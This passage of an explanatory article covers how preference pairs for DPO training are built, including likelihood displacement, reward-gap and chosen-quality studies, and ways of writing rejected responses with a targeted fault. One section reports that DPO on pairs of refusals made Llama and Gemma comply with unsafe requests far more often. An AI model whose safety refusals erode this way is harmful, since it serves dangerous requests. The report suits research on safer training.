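| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 22 times as likely, so the DPO loss has gone down. But "Yes" has gained the most, because the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the fact that "No" is less negative than "Never".

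Displacement also occurred when the two words had opposite meanings, but the difference in meaning affected where the probability went. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The words that gained probability were other forms of "yes", such as the same word in lower case, so the change did no harm.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each token position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

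$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The score is high when the rejected response's vector points the same way as the chosen one's and is at least as long. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two responses can therefore have similar wording without causing displacement, and the similarity that matters depends on the model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs that are similar by measures taken from the model.

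### Two refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response; otherwise, a reward model decided. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

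After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The results on new prompts were similar. Training had made the chosen refusals less likely, and the models complied with the requests instead. Breaking the ties at random led to similar results, so a poor tie-breaker did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered the refusal rate.

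The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. These were more likely to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. Training on them raised the refusal rate more than training on the full dataset with an added imitation loss on the chosen responses. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

This experiment is an extreme case, because every prompt was an unsafe request and in most pairs neither response was meaningfully better. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there. Still, the experiment is the clearest demonstration that training on pairs of acceptable responses can weaken the behaviour that both show.

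### Changing the loss instead of the data

Later research has mostly looked for a training method that avoids the problem. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that a model can make the DPO loss arbitrarily small just by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero. Suppose the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, a ratio of 4. If they fall to 0.04 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 40 and the loss is lower, even though the chosen response is now a tenth as likely.

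Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture in the example is about 0.05 after the change. The ratio falls from 4 to about 0.8 (0.04 divided by 0.05), so the loss goes up. The mixture can never fall below half of the reference model's probability, however rare the rejected response becomes. So if the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response must keep at least half of its original probability. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with a single pair.

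They also trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, to make the effects easy to see. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, whereas under Bounded-DPO the chosen response became more likely. In ordinary training runs, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 25.3 for DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. These gains are modest and come from single runs, but they appear at both model sizes.

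*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) limits how strongly training lowers the probability of a rejected response that is already improbable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that discourages changes in the total probability of the two responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines other ways to measure drift from the reference model.

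*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) challenges the practice of filtering out difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and uses a curriculum that takes each pair's difficulty into account when ordering the training. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two earlier remedies for displacement, one that adds an imitation loss to DPO and one that penalises the model when a chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start. Some of the trouble with small gaps thus comes from how standard DPO handles them, and a different method may be able to use pairs that DPO cannot.

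### How Olmo 3 made its rejected responses worse

The Olmo 3 team came across this problem while trying to improve their data. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, a pool of models answered each prompt and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. For Olmo 3, the team updated the pool of models and switched to a newer judge, GPT-4.1, but the new pairs worked no better than the old ones. They suspected that nearly all the models in the pool were now so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed.

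They changed the method so that weaker models always contributed some of the answers to each prompt and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected response. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on each set of pairs.

| Preference pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and models | 55.4 |
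| The same, with weaker models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer over small model's | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-over-small pairs combined | 60.4 |

Together, the two changes added 2 points, mainly by making the rejected responses worse. This supports the developers' suspicion, although they did not measure how much the gap had shrunk. The worse responses may also have differed more in length from the chosen ones, a difference the developers limited separately for chat prompts.

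The averages don't show some large differences between benchmarks. Updating the judge and the models raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.2 to 47.5, but lowered the score for instruction following from 84.5 to 80.8. The newer pairs were therefore already better for some purposes before the developers lowered the quality of the rejected responses. In the last row (60.4), more than two-thirds of the gain over the large-against-small pairs alone comes from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

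The gap between the two models was much larger in the pairs for the versions of Olmo 3 that reason at length. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which averaged 83.2 on a set of reasoning benchmarks, wrote the chosen responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, which averaged 35.1, wrote the rejected responses. A development version of Olmo 3 started at 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs, from the same starting point, raised it to 72.9. The developers filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other model developers, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected response could provide a useful contrast.

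### Ranking lower and failing a standard

Most of these experiments concern the size of the quality gap between the two responses. They support choosing a rejected response that is much worse than the chosen one, but not necessarily one that is clearly undesirable. For example, the lowest-scoring answer in Olmo 3's pool may have been acceptable. The refusal experiment comes closest to testing a stated standard, because the pairs that worked tended to contain a refusal and an answer that complied with an unsafe request.

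In the missed-dose example, the clumsy answer, (a), ranks below the pharmacist advice, but both tell the user not to take two tablets and to ask a pharmacist. Pairing them can teach a model to write better prose, but it is a poor way to teach the model about overdoses. Like a pair of refusals, the two answers agree on the most important point, so if training made both less likely, answers that recommend a double dose could become more likely.

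A rater can fault the dangerous answer, (b), without seeing the other response, because it tells the user to take two tablets. It differs from the pharmacist advice on exactly that point. If both responses lost probability, much of it might go to other ways of saying no, as it went to other forms of "yes" in the one-word experiment, although longer answers may behave differently.

To train a model to meet the standard, a pair needs a chosen response that passes it and a rejected response that fails it. A large gap in quality doesn't guarantee this, since an excellent answer can be far better than a safe but unhelpful one that also passes. A pair can also fall short because both responses fail. If both answers recommend a double dose and one adds a warning about side effects, a rater might reasonably prefer the one with the warning, but training on that pair would still favour dangerous advice.

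## How much worse is enough, and how good the chosen response must be

Widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the gains levelled off once the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale, and in two other studies the widest gaps gave worse results than moderate ones. Evidence is more divided on how good the chosen response must be. One group found that improving it matters far more than widening the gap, while another found that it only needs to be about as good as what the model already writes.

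### The worst of 200 responses

A common way to build on-policy pairs is to have the model write about five responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that drawing more samples often made the results worse, even though the best response improves and the gap between the two widens. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, using prompts from UltraFeedback, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate, or how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, after a statistical correction for length.

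One of the four, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a win rate of 23.8% before preference training. The table shows its win rate after training on best-and-worst pairs. The middle column gives the worst response's expected score, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Responses per prompt | Expected worst score (standard deviations below the mean) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
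| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.7 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

How bad the worst response is depends on how many are sampled. The worst of five is a below-average answer of a kind the model often writes, while the worst of 200 is a rare failure.

To separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses, the researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and training four models on each took 84 runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached its best result, 48.2%, when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was two below. That is 3 points more than it reached with the best and worst of five responses, and 5 more than with the best and worst of 200. With the same chosen response but a rejected one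 that was one standard deviation above the mean, it reached only 34.6%. None of the 84 runs left a model worse than it had started.

A smaller experiment with 400 responses per prompt shows how the win rate depends on the rejected response.

| Rejected response | Win rate, best response chosen | Win rate, response 2 SD above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
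| 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |

A wide range of rejected responses seems to work, and the position Xiao and colleagues call crucial, two standard deviations below the mean, looks like the lower end of that range. When the chosen response was the best one, an average rejected response did almost as well as one near the bottom. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which pairing the best response with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

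The sudden drop in win rate at the bottom is harder to explain. Moving the rejected response from the mean to two standard deviations below it changed the win rate by less than a point, but moving it from there to the worst response lowered the win rate by 7 points. That last step is only about one standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. Perhaps the worst responses have different kinds of flaws, such as breaking off or repeating themselves. Pairs with a rejected response three or four standard deviations below the mean did about as badly as pairs with the worst, but this adds little evidence because, among 200 responses, the one closest to those positions is usually the worst.

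Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. Since the rejected responses stayed equally bad, the earlier decline probably came from the rejected responses used there. The researchers describe the worst of five as approximating two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, it is usually closer to one standard deviation below, and it falls as low as two for only about 11% of prompts. The rule may work because the exact position between one and two hardly matters.

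The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier published result of 48.2% for DPO on the same model with the ordinary five-sample rule, which matches their best pairing.

### Low training loss, weaker models

Xiao and colleagues suggest that using the worst responses as the rejected ones does harm through overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a way that does not carry over to new prompts. They recorded the training loss for six sets of pairs, all with the best response as the chosen one. When the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, the loss stopped falling early, probably because the two responses were too hard to tell apart. The loss fell furthest when the rejected response was the worst one, yet that model performed worse than models whose loss stayed higher.

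They also argue mathematically that a wide gap in reward would leave the model little to learn. The best and worst of $n$ responses are roughly $2\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations apart, or about 3.6 for 5 responses and 6.9 for 400, and $\log\sigma(d)$ approaches zero as the difference $d$ in reward grows. But the DPO loss contains only the model's log-probabilities, not the reward scores. The derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) confirms that a pair's weight in the gradient depends on the model's own margin between the responses, so a wide gap in reward can reduce that weight faster only if it also makes the responses easier to tell apart.

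"Overfitting" may also be the wrong word. Training made a single pass over the data, so each pair was new to the model when it came up, and the loss on it is close to a test on unseen data. A low loss then means that the model had learned a difference that held across prompts. The worst of several hundred responses may share obvious faults, such as being gibberish. The model would quickly learn to avoid those faults, the pairs would lose most of their weight, and the model would get little training on the subtler differences between good and ordinary answers. This explanation is an inference that the loss curves alone cannot confirm.

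### Pairs of good responses

In *AIR* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues varied the gap and the overall quality of the pairs in separate experiments. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model that Geng and colleagues also used, on sets of 30,000 pairs. For each prompt, they collected four responses from that model and four from other open models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each from 0 to 9.

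Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points scored 1.3 points higher than those trained on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than those trained on pairs with a gap of 4 or more. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they led by only 0.2 points over the narrow gaps but by 11.8 over the wide ones. The pattern was the same when another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did the scoring.

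Wide gaps did much more harm than narrow ones in the *AIR* experiment, whereas the narrowest gaps were the worst in the reward-position study. The difference may come from which prompts and models supplied the pairs. Xiao and colleagues used the same prompts and the same model's responses for every gap. In the *AIR* experiment, only prompts whose responses varied widely in score could supply a gap of 4 or more, and He and colleagues found separately that such uneven prompts make poorer training data. Most of the 17 models in their pool had average scores between 6 and 7, but one small model, Phi-3-mini, averaged 3.6. It probably wrote many of the rejected responses in the wide-gap pairs, so the trained model could have learned to avoid Phi-3-mini's style rather than bad answers in general.

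In the second experiment, the researchers kept the distribution of gaps the same and varied the score of the chosen response. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher on average than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore better than a pair scored 3 and 1, even though the gap is the same.

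If the chosen response scores 8 or 9 and the gap is 2 or 3, the rejected response scores from 5 to 7. One version of the researchers' judging instructions describes responses scoring 6 or 7 as strong with minor room for improvement, and those scoring 4 or 5 as adequate. The judge in this experiment did not see those descriptions, but many of the rejected responses were probably acceptable answers. A rejected response therefore does not have to be clearly undesirable to be useful for teaching general quality.

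The two rules helped less when He and colleagues applied them one after the other to 14,000 pairs. Limiting the gap raised the average from 42.2 to 42.6, and then requiring higher scores raised it to 44.0.

The best gap also depends on the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable margin between the two responses, and finds that the right setting depends on how much the dataset's reward gaps vary. On a dataset with small gaps, too strict a setting sharply lowered performance and led to repetitive text. On one with large gaps, too loose a setting gave weaker results.

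Some developers now set minimums for both the quality of the chosen response and the score gap between the two responses. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from documents, requires a larger gap when the chosen response is mediocre. If the better response scores between 800 and 900 points, the other must score at least 400 points lower. Its developers deliberately kept degenerate text among the rejected responses.

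### Eight answers to the missed-dose question

To see how these rules differ, suppose a model writes eight answers to the missed-dose question in this order, and a judge scores each from 0 to 9.

| Answer | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not take two, ask a pharmacist; wordy | 7 |
| 2 | Do not take two, ask a pharmacist; gives the reason | 8 |
| 3 | Take two tablets tonight | 3 |
| 4 | Do not take two; no reason or next step | 6 |
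| 5 | Do not take two, ask a pharmacist; clumsy | 5 |
| 6 | The same advice as answer 2, but clearer and more complete | 9 |
| 7 | Gibberish | 0 |
| 8 | Do not take two, ask a pharmacist; very brief | 7 |

The rules select these pairs, if we leave out any limits on length and on which model wrote what:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of all eight | 6 | 7 | 9 |
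| Closest to 2 SD above and below the mean | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Best of all eight, worst of the first five | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Best and worst of the first four, with LLM-jp-4's minimums | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *AIR*: chosen score of at least 8, gap of 2 or 3 | 6 | 1, 4 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| *AIR*, with the other possible chosen response | 2 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |

The mean score is 5.6 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so two standard deviations below the mean is about 0.2. The gibberish answer scores closest to that. With only eight samples, this rule is no different from taking the worst answer.

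The *AIR* rule allows five pairs. Both answers in each pair tell the user not to take two tablets, so none of the pairs would teach the model about overdoses. Two of the other rules pick the overdose answer, but only because it came early. If the gibberish had been among the first four answers, both rules would have picked it instead. A single score ranks the answers by overall quality and doesn't show which standard a bad answer fails.

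### When the chosen response improves

Pan and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from several sources and ranked them with a reward model as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then kept the rank of either the chosen or the rejected response fixed and varied the other's. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. These are the win rates after training on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

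| Best response chosen | Win rate | Worst response rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over high | 33.6% | Low chosen | 25.8% |
| Over medium | 34.2% | Medium chosen | 26.7% |
| Over low | 34.5% | High chosen | 30.9% |
| Over worst | 36.5% | Best chosen | 36.5% |

Making the rejected response worse added 3 points, while making the chosen response better added almost 11. The reward gap alone cannot explain this, because the average gap was 2.3 between best and high and 3.6 between low and worst, yet the pairs with the smaller gap did much better. The widest gap did no harm here, perhaps because the worst of a few responses is rarely as bad as the worst of 200.

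A second experiment controlled the gap more closely. The negative reward scores have no special meaning.

| Pairs | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Worse chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Worse chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| Chosen responses from the first row, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
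| Chosen responses from the third row, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap raised it by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another. The changes in reward were of similar size in both kinds of comparison. For each point of reward, improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 2 to 4 points, and widening the gap raised it by less than 1. However, keeping the gap constant required improving the rejected responses along with the chosen ones.

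Pan and colleagues use the ratio formula to explain why the rejected response has only a small effect. If the chosen responses contain almost no gibberish, it matters little whether gibberish makes up 10% or 30% of the rejected ones, because in both cases training suppresses something the model hardly ever writes.

They also prove a result for the case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the average push from the rejected responses is proportional to

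$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

When the rejected responses are random samples from the model, lowering their probability moves the model in no particular direction on average, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one. DPO then mainly trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses. The result does not apply to rejected responses selected for being bad, because those are not random samples.

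### Chosen responses no better than the model's own

Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the chosen response. In their first test, they removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 56.1. For the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0, and SFT lowered it to 54.0.

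They then compared their weak pairs with the Tülu 3 preference data, whose GPT-4o scores had cost about $10,000. Both datasets used the same prompts, and training started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT in both cases. In the weak pairs, the chosen response again came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On one arithmetic problem, the larger model correctly answered that four cupcakes were left over, while the smaller one did not count the teacher and an assistant and answered six.

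| Training data | Chosen quality (1–5) | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Tülu 3 pairs | 4.44 | 63.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 3.98 | 63.4 | 36.1 |

The difference of 0.4 in the averages is too small to show that the weak pairs are better, especially since the researchers tried several settings and random seeds and kept the best run. But it is striking that the weak pairs matched the stronger data. A similar test with OLMo 2 gave 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with the original ones.

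On average, the Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses was about as good as the model being trained, at 57.5 against 57.2. In some subjects it was much better, scoring 63.1 against 31.2 on a test of competition mathematics, so the label "weak" doesn't fit it in every subject. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is a clearer example of a weak model, since it averaged only 45.8. Training with its responses as chosen and those of a half-billion-parameter model as rejected still raised the trained model's average from 57.2 to 59.3.

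To measure the effect of chosen quality, Geng and colleagues grouped their 21 Qwen datasets by which model wrote the chosen responses and took the best result from each group. The results improved until the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one in training. They hardly changed after that, even though taking the best result favoured the stronger models, which had more possible partners (six for the largest model, but only one for the 1.5-billion-parameter model). SFT results, by contrast, improved steadily with the quality of the responses, and SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one in training.

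### Comparing the two studies

Both studies trained the same model with DPO, so the disagreement must come from the data, the training settings or the tests.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scores | Reward model, no fixed range | GPT-4o, from 1 to 5 |
| What varied | Rank among five responses to a prompt | Size of the Qwen model that wrote the response |
| Main measure | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 benchmarks |

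The choice of benchmark probably explains part of it. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 benchmarks in the average, so a gain of 8.7 points there would raise the average by only 0.8. On the three other benchmarks in Pan and colleagues' controlled comparison, improving the chosen responses added about 2 points. But the choice of benchmark cannot explain everything, because training on the weak Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got with their best responses.

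The two studies may also cover different ranges of quality. UltraFeedback includes many responses from older models, so the lower-ranked responses in Pan and colleagues' data may be worse than Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own. Improving the chosen response from that low a level would help in both studies. Geng and colleagues got only 15.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference in quality ranges is an inference, since the two studies' scores have no common scale. Scoring both sets of responses with the same reward model would test it.

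The *AIR* results offer a partial check on the idea of a threshold, because they come from the same trained model and include that model's own average score, 6.7 out of 9. Pairs with a chosen score of 6 or less were below this average and pairs with 8 or 9 were above it, which fits a threshold. But pairs with 8 or 9 also gave better results than pairs with a chosen score of 7, which is already slightly above the average. So chosen responses worse than the model's own are a poor choice in all three studies, while the benefit of using much better ones seems to depend on the data and on what the benchmarks measure.

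## Producing rejected responses that show a particular fault

The lowest-scored sample does not always have the fault that developers want to train away. Developers can instead pick the fault first, then produce a response that has it but is otherwise as good as the chosen one. The dangerous answer about the missed dose, (b), is an example.

Developers do this in several ways, each with its own typical failure.

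| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fault | A good answer | The same answer, rewritten to contain the fault | The rewrite adds other faults, or none |
| Revise | A corrected version of a poor answer | The poor answer | The revision changes more than the fault |
| Opposite instructions | An answer to "be harmless" | An answer to "be harmful" | The model ignores an instruction or overacts it |
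| Principles | An answer written with a list of principles | An answer written without it | The second answer may have no fault |
| Checkable answers | A sample that passes the check | A sample that fails it | A right answer may rest on wrong reasoning |

### Adding a fault to a good answer

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a question, a good answer and a type of error, and asked it to rewrite the answer to include an error of that type. The three types were factual or calculation mistakes, flawed logic, and invented information. The model did this to its own training data, taken from UltraFeedback, so the method didn't need a stronger model or a judge.

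Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 64.3 over seven benchmark scores. DPO with UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected responses raised this to 64.8, and DPO with the rewritten ones raised it to 69.4. Much of the gain comes from two of the seven scores, both from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overall average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but the average of the other five scores fell from 62.6 to 61.0.

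It is less clear that models learn to avoid the specific fault in the rewrites. Asking for unspecified errors gave an average score of 68.5, compared with 70.2 for a mixture of the three types, so most of the gain did not depend on naming the fault. Adding only mistakes of fact or calculation lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5 to 69.6.

In mathematics, the edits can be much smaller. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, sampled five solutions to each problem and picked a correct one. They then had the same model damage individual steps by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens, for example by changing a number. Each training pair consisted of a correct step and its damaged copy, both following the same earlier steps. Almost any such edit makes a correct calculation wrong, so they did not need a judge to check the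 result.

Training on these pairs together with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.2 to 59.9. Either kind of pair alone gave about 58. GPT-4o sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Wrong substitutions and missing terms became less common when training used the damaged steps, but not with ordinary DPO. Misunderstandings of the problem, which the edits did not target, became more common under both methods.

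Outside mathematics, the instructions to the rewriting model matter more. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes 130,852 pairs for medical tasks, in which GPT-4o made each rejected answer "marginally wrong" with one of 12 error types chosen at random. The types range from factual inaccuracy to spelling errors. The pairs therefore mix errors that fail a standard that matters to patients, such as a wrong dose, with errors that mostly make an answer rank lower, such as a spelling mistake.

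A further check can catch rewrites that go wrong. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) starts from a list of criteria and a response that meets them all. It prompts for a plausible response that breaks only the targeted criteria, checks the result, and can then use a second prompt to switch a single criterion from met to unmet, or back. For the missed-dose question, the criteria might be correct advice on doubling, a next step and a clear style. If the rewrite recommended two tablets but also left out the next step, the second prompt would restore it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar prompt to produce data for reward models, with instructions to make one attribute much worse and keep all others the same.

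### Revising a poor answer

The process can also start from a flawed response and improve it, instead of adding a fault to a good one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). The model in training answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The rejected response then shows a fault the model really has, whereas an added fault may be one it would never make.

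The researchers built 32,000 such pairs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the answers and GPT-4-turbo revising them. For comparison, they also had GPT-4-turbo pick the better of two Llama answers, and had it write a fresh answer to use as the chosen response over Llama's own. They trained on each set with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)\big).$$

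Unlike DPO, this loss treats the two changes in log-probability separately, so it always pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The table shows the change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Pairs | June version, DPO | June version, APO-zero | August version, DPO | August version, APO-zero |
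|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Better of two Llama answers over the other | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

In both the first and last rows, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama the rejected one, but only the revisions stayed close to the original. They did 5.6 to 10.8 points better than the fresh answers, which is good evidence for keeping the two responses otherwise the same.

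The revisions' advantage over ordinary judged pairs is less certain. With DPO, they did worse on the June version of the test and about the same on the August version. Each figure also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, so all the gains look larger than they would on new questions.

Even a careful revision may change too much. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, an answer miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrects the count, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and drops a closing question to the user. Their instructions were to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. To target one fault, the instructions would have to name only that fault.

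A model can also revise its own work. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, had a judge score solutions from 0 to 1 and sent those below 0.4 back to the model that wrote them. The model had up to five attempts to repair local mistakes without changing its overall approach. A repaired solution was added to the data only if its score rose, which removed solutions too flawed to fix. This method doesn't need a stronger model, but it relies on the judge's score to tell whether a repair succeeded, so a solution that only looks better could pass.

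### Giving one model opposite instructions

Another method produces both responses from scratch. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made two versions of each prompt that differed by only a few words. One asked for a harmless response, for example, and the other for a harmful one. The same model answered both, and its answer to the first automatically became the chosen response. For the missed-dose question, the two instructions might be "give safe advice" and "give unsafe advice". Keeping the instructions nearly identical helps prevent the answers from differing in other ways.

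The researchers compared this method with sampling two answers to the same prompt and having the model judge them, using LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on each set of pairs and checked it against human judgments of harmlessness. At 7 billion parameters, the reward model trained on pairs from opposite instructions matched the human judgments 52.4% of the time, barely above chance, and the one trained on judged pairs matched them 35.6% of the time. Even so, GPT-4 chose the language model trained with opposite instructions in 84.8% of comparisons on harmlessness.

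With the 30-billion-parameter model, that preference fell to 60.3%, probably because the larger model was a better judge. A second test supports this explanation, because results became much worse when the smaller model relabelled the answers written under opposite instructions, while relabelling by the larger model made little difference to harmlessness and improved story outlines. Today's judges are far stronger than either model, so automatic labels are probably less of an advantage now, but control over the fault is still useful.

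The instructions can also produce an exaggerated version of the fault. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the rejected response cheerfully encourages the user to make an accusation while admitting that nothing justifies it. A model that gives bad advice by mistake would rarely sound like that, and training on such a response could teach a model to avoid the tone instead of the bad advice.

### Answers with and without principles

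Sometimes the fault is a missing trait, such as warmth or candour. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person principles for each of 11 characters, including caring, sarcastic and deliberately harmful ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses after being given the principles. The smaller model being trained wrote the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without them.

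The two responses therefore come from different models, only one of which saw the principles, so the student may pick up GLM's habits along with the character. Having one model write both responses would remove the difference between models.

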